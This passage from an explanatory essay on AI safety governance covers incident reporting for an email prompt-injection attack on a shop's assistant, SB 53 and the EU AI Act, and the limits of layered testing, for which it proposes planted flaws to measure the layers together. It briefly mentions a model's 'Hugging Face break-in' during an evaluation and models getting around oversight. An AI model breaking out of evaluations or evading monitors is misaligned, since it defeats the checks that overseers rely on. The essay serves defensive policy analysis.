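If the shop's email attack also worked on other assistants built on the same model, a shared report could reach the model's publisher as well as the shop. But wider sharing could give attackers more chances to learn of a flaw before anyone fixes it, so recipients need to agree on when to publish. The consultation helped make the form easier to use, but it can't show whether companies will repair flaws faster.

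### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. As Goyal and colleagues explain, the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. This is a serious gap, because companies often test their most capable models before anyone else can use them.

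The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to carry out adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. OpenAI has written one governance framework to cover both laws. The framework's risk processes apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight.

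In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, and says OpenAI will support state laws until Congress acts. Later, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but left open who would enforce this. They also suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published.

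Rules for frontier developers do little to protect the shop's customers, since the shop only adapts a model that someone else trained. The customers depend mostly on ordinary consumer, privacy and discrimination law, and on whether the shop chooses to test.

### Do more layers create false comfort?

A long list of tests can make people feel safer than they should. Each team may assume another will catch what it misses, and managers may count the tests without asking what each one covers.

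Suppose a company has four layers that each miss 10% of flaws. If they fail independently, one flaw in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 5% of flaws are invisible to every layer, and each layer independently misses 10% of the rest, about 5% of all flaws get through, or 500 times as many. Adding a fifth layer of the same kind would make almost no difference.

This is a good argument against trusting the number of layers, but a weak one for using fewer, because a company that relied only on a bounty would miss the same 5% and many others. It would do better to measure the layers together. The shop could plant new flaws in its test copy without telling the testers, then record which methods find each one. OpenAI similarly uses artificial cases of severe misbehaviour to check its monitor. Planted flaws can reveal a layer that catches nothing, although they can't represent flaws that nobody has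 thought of.

The shop should also decide before testing which results would stop the launch. If it waits until the results arrive and the launch date is already public, its managers can easily explain away a bad one. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which shows that it can act on bad results.
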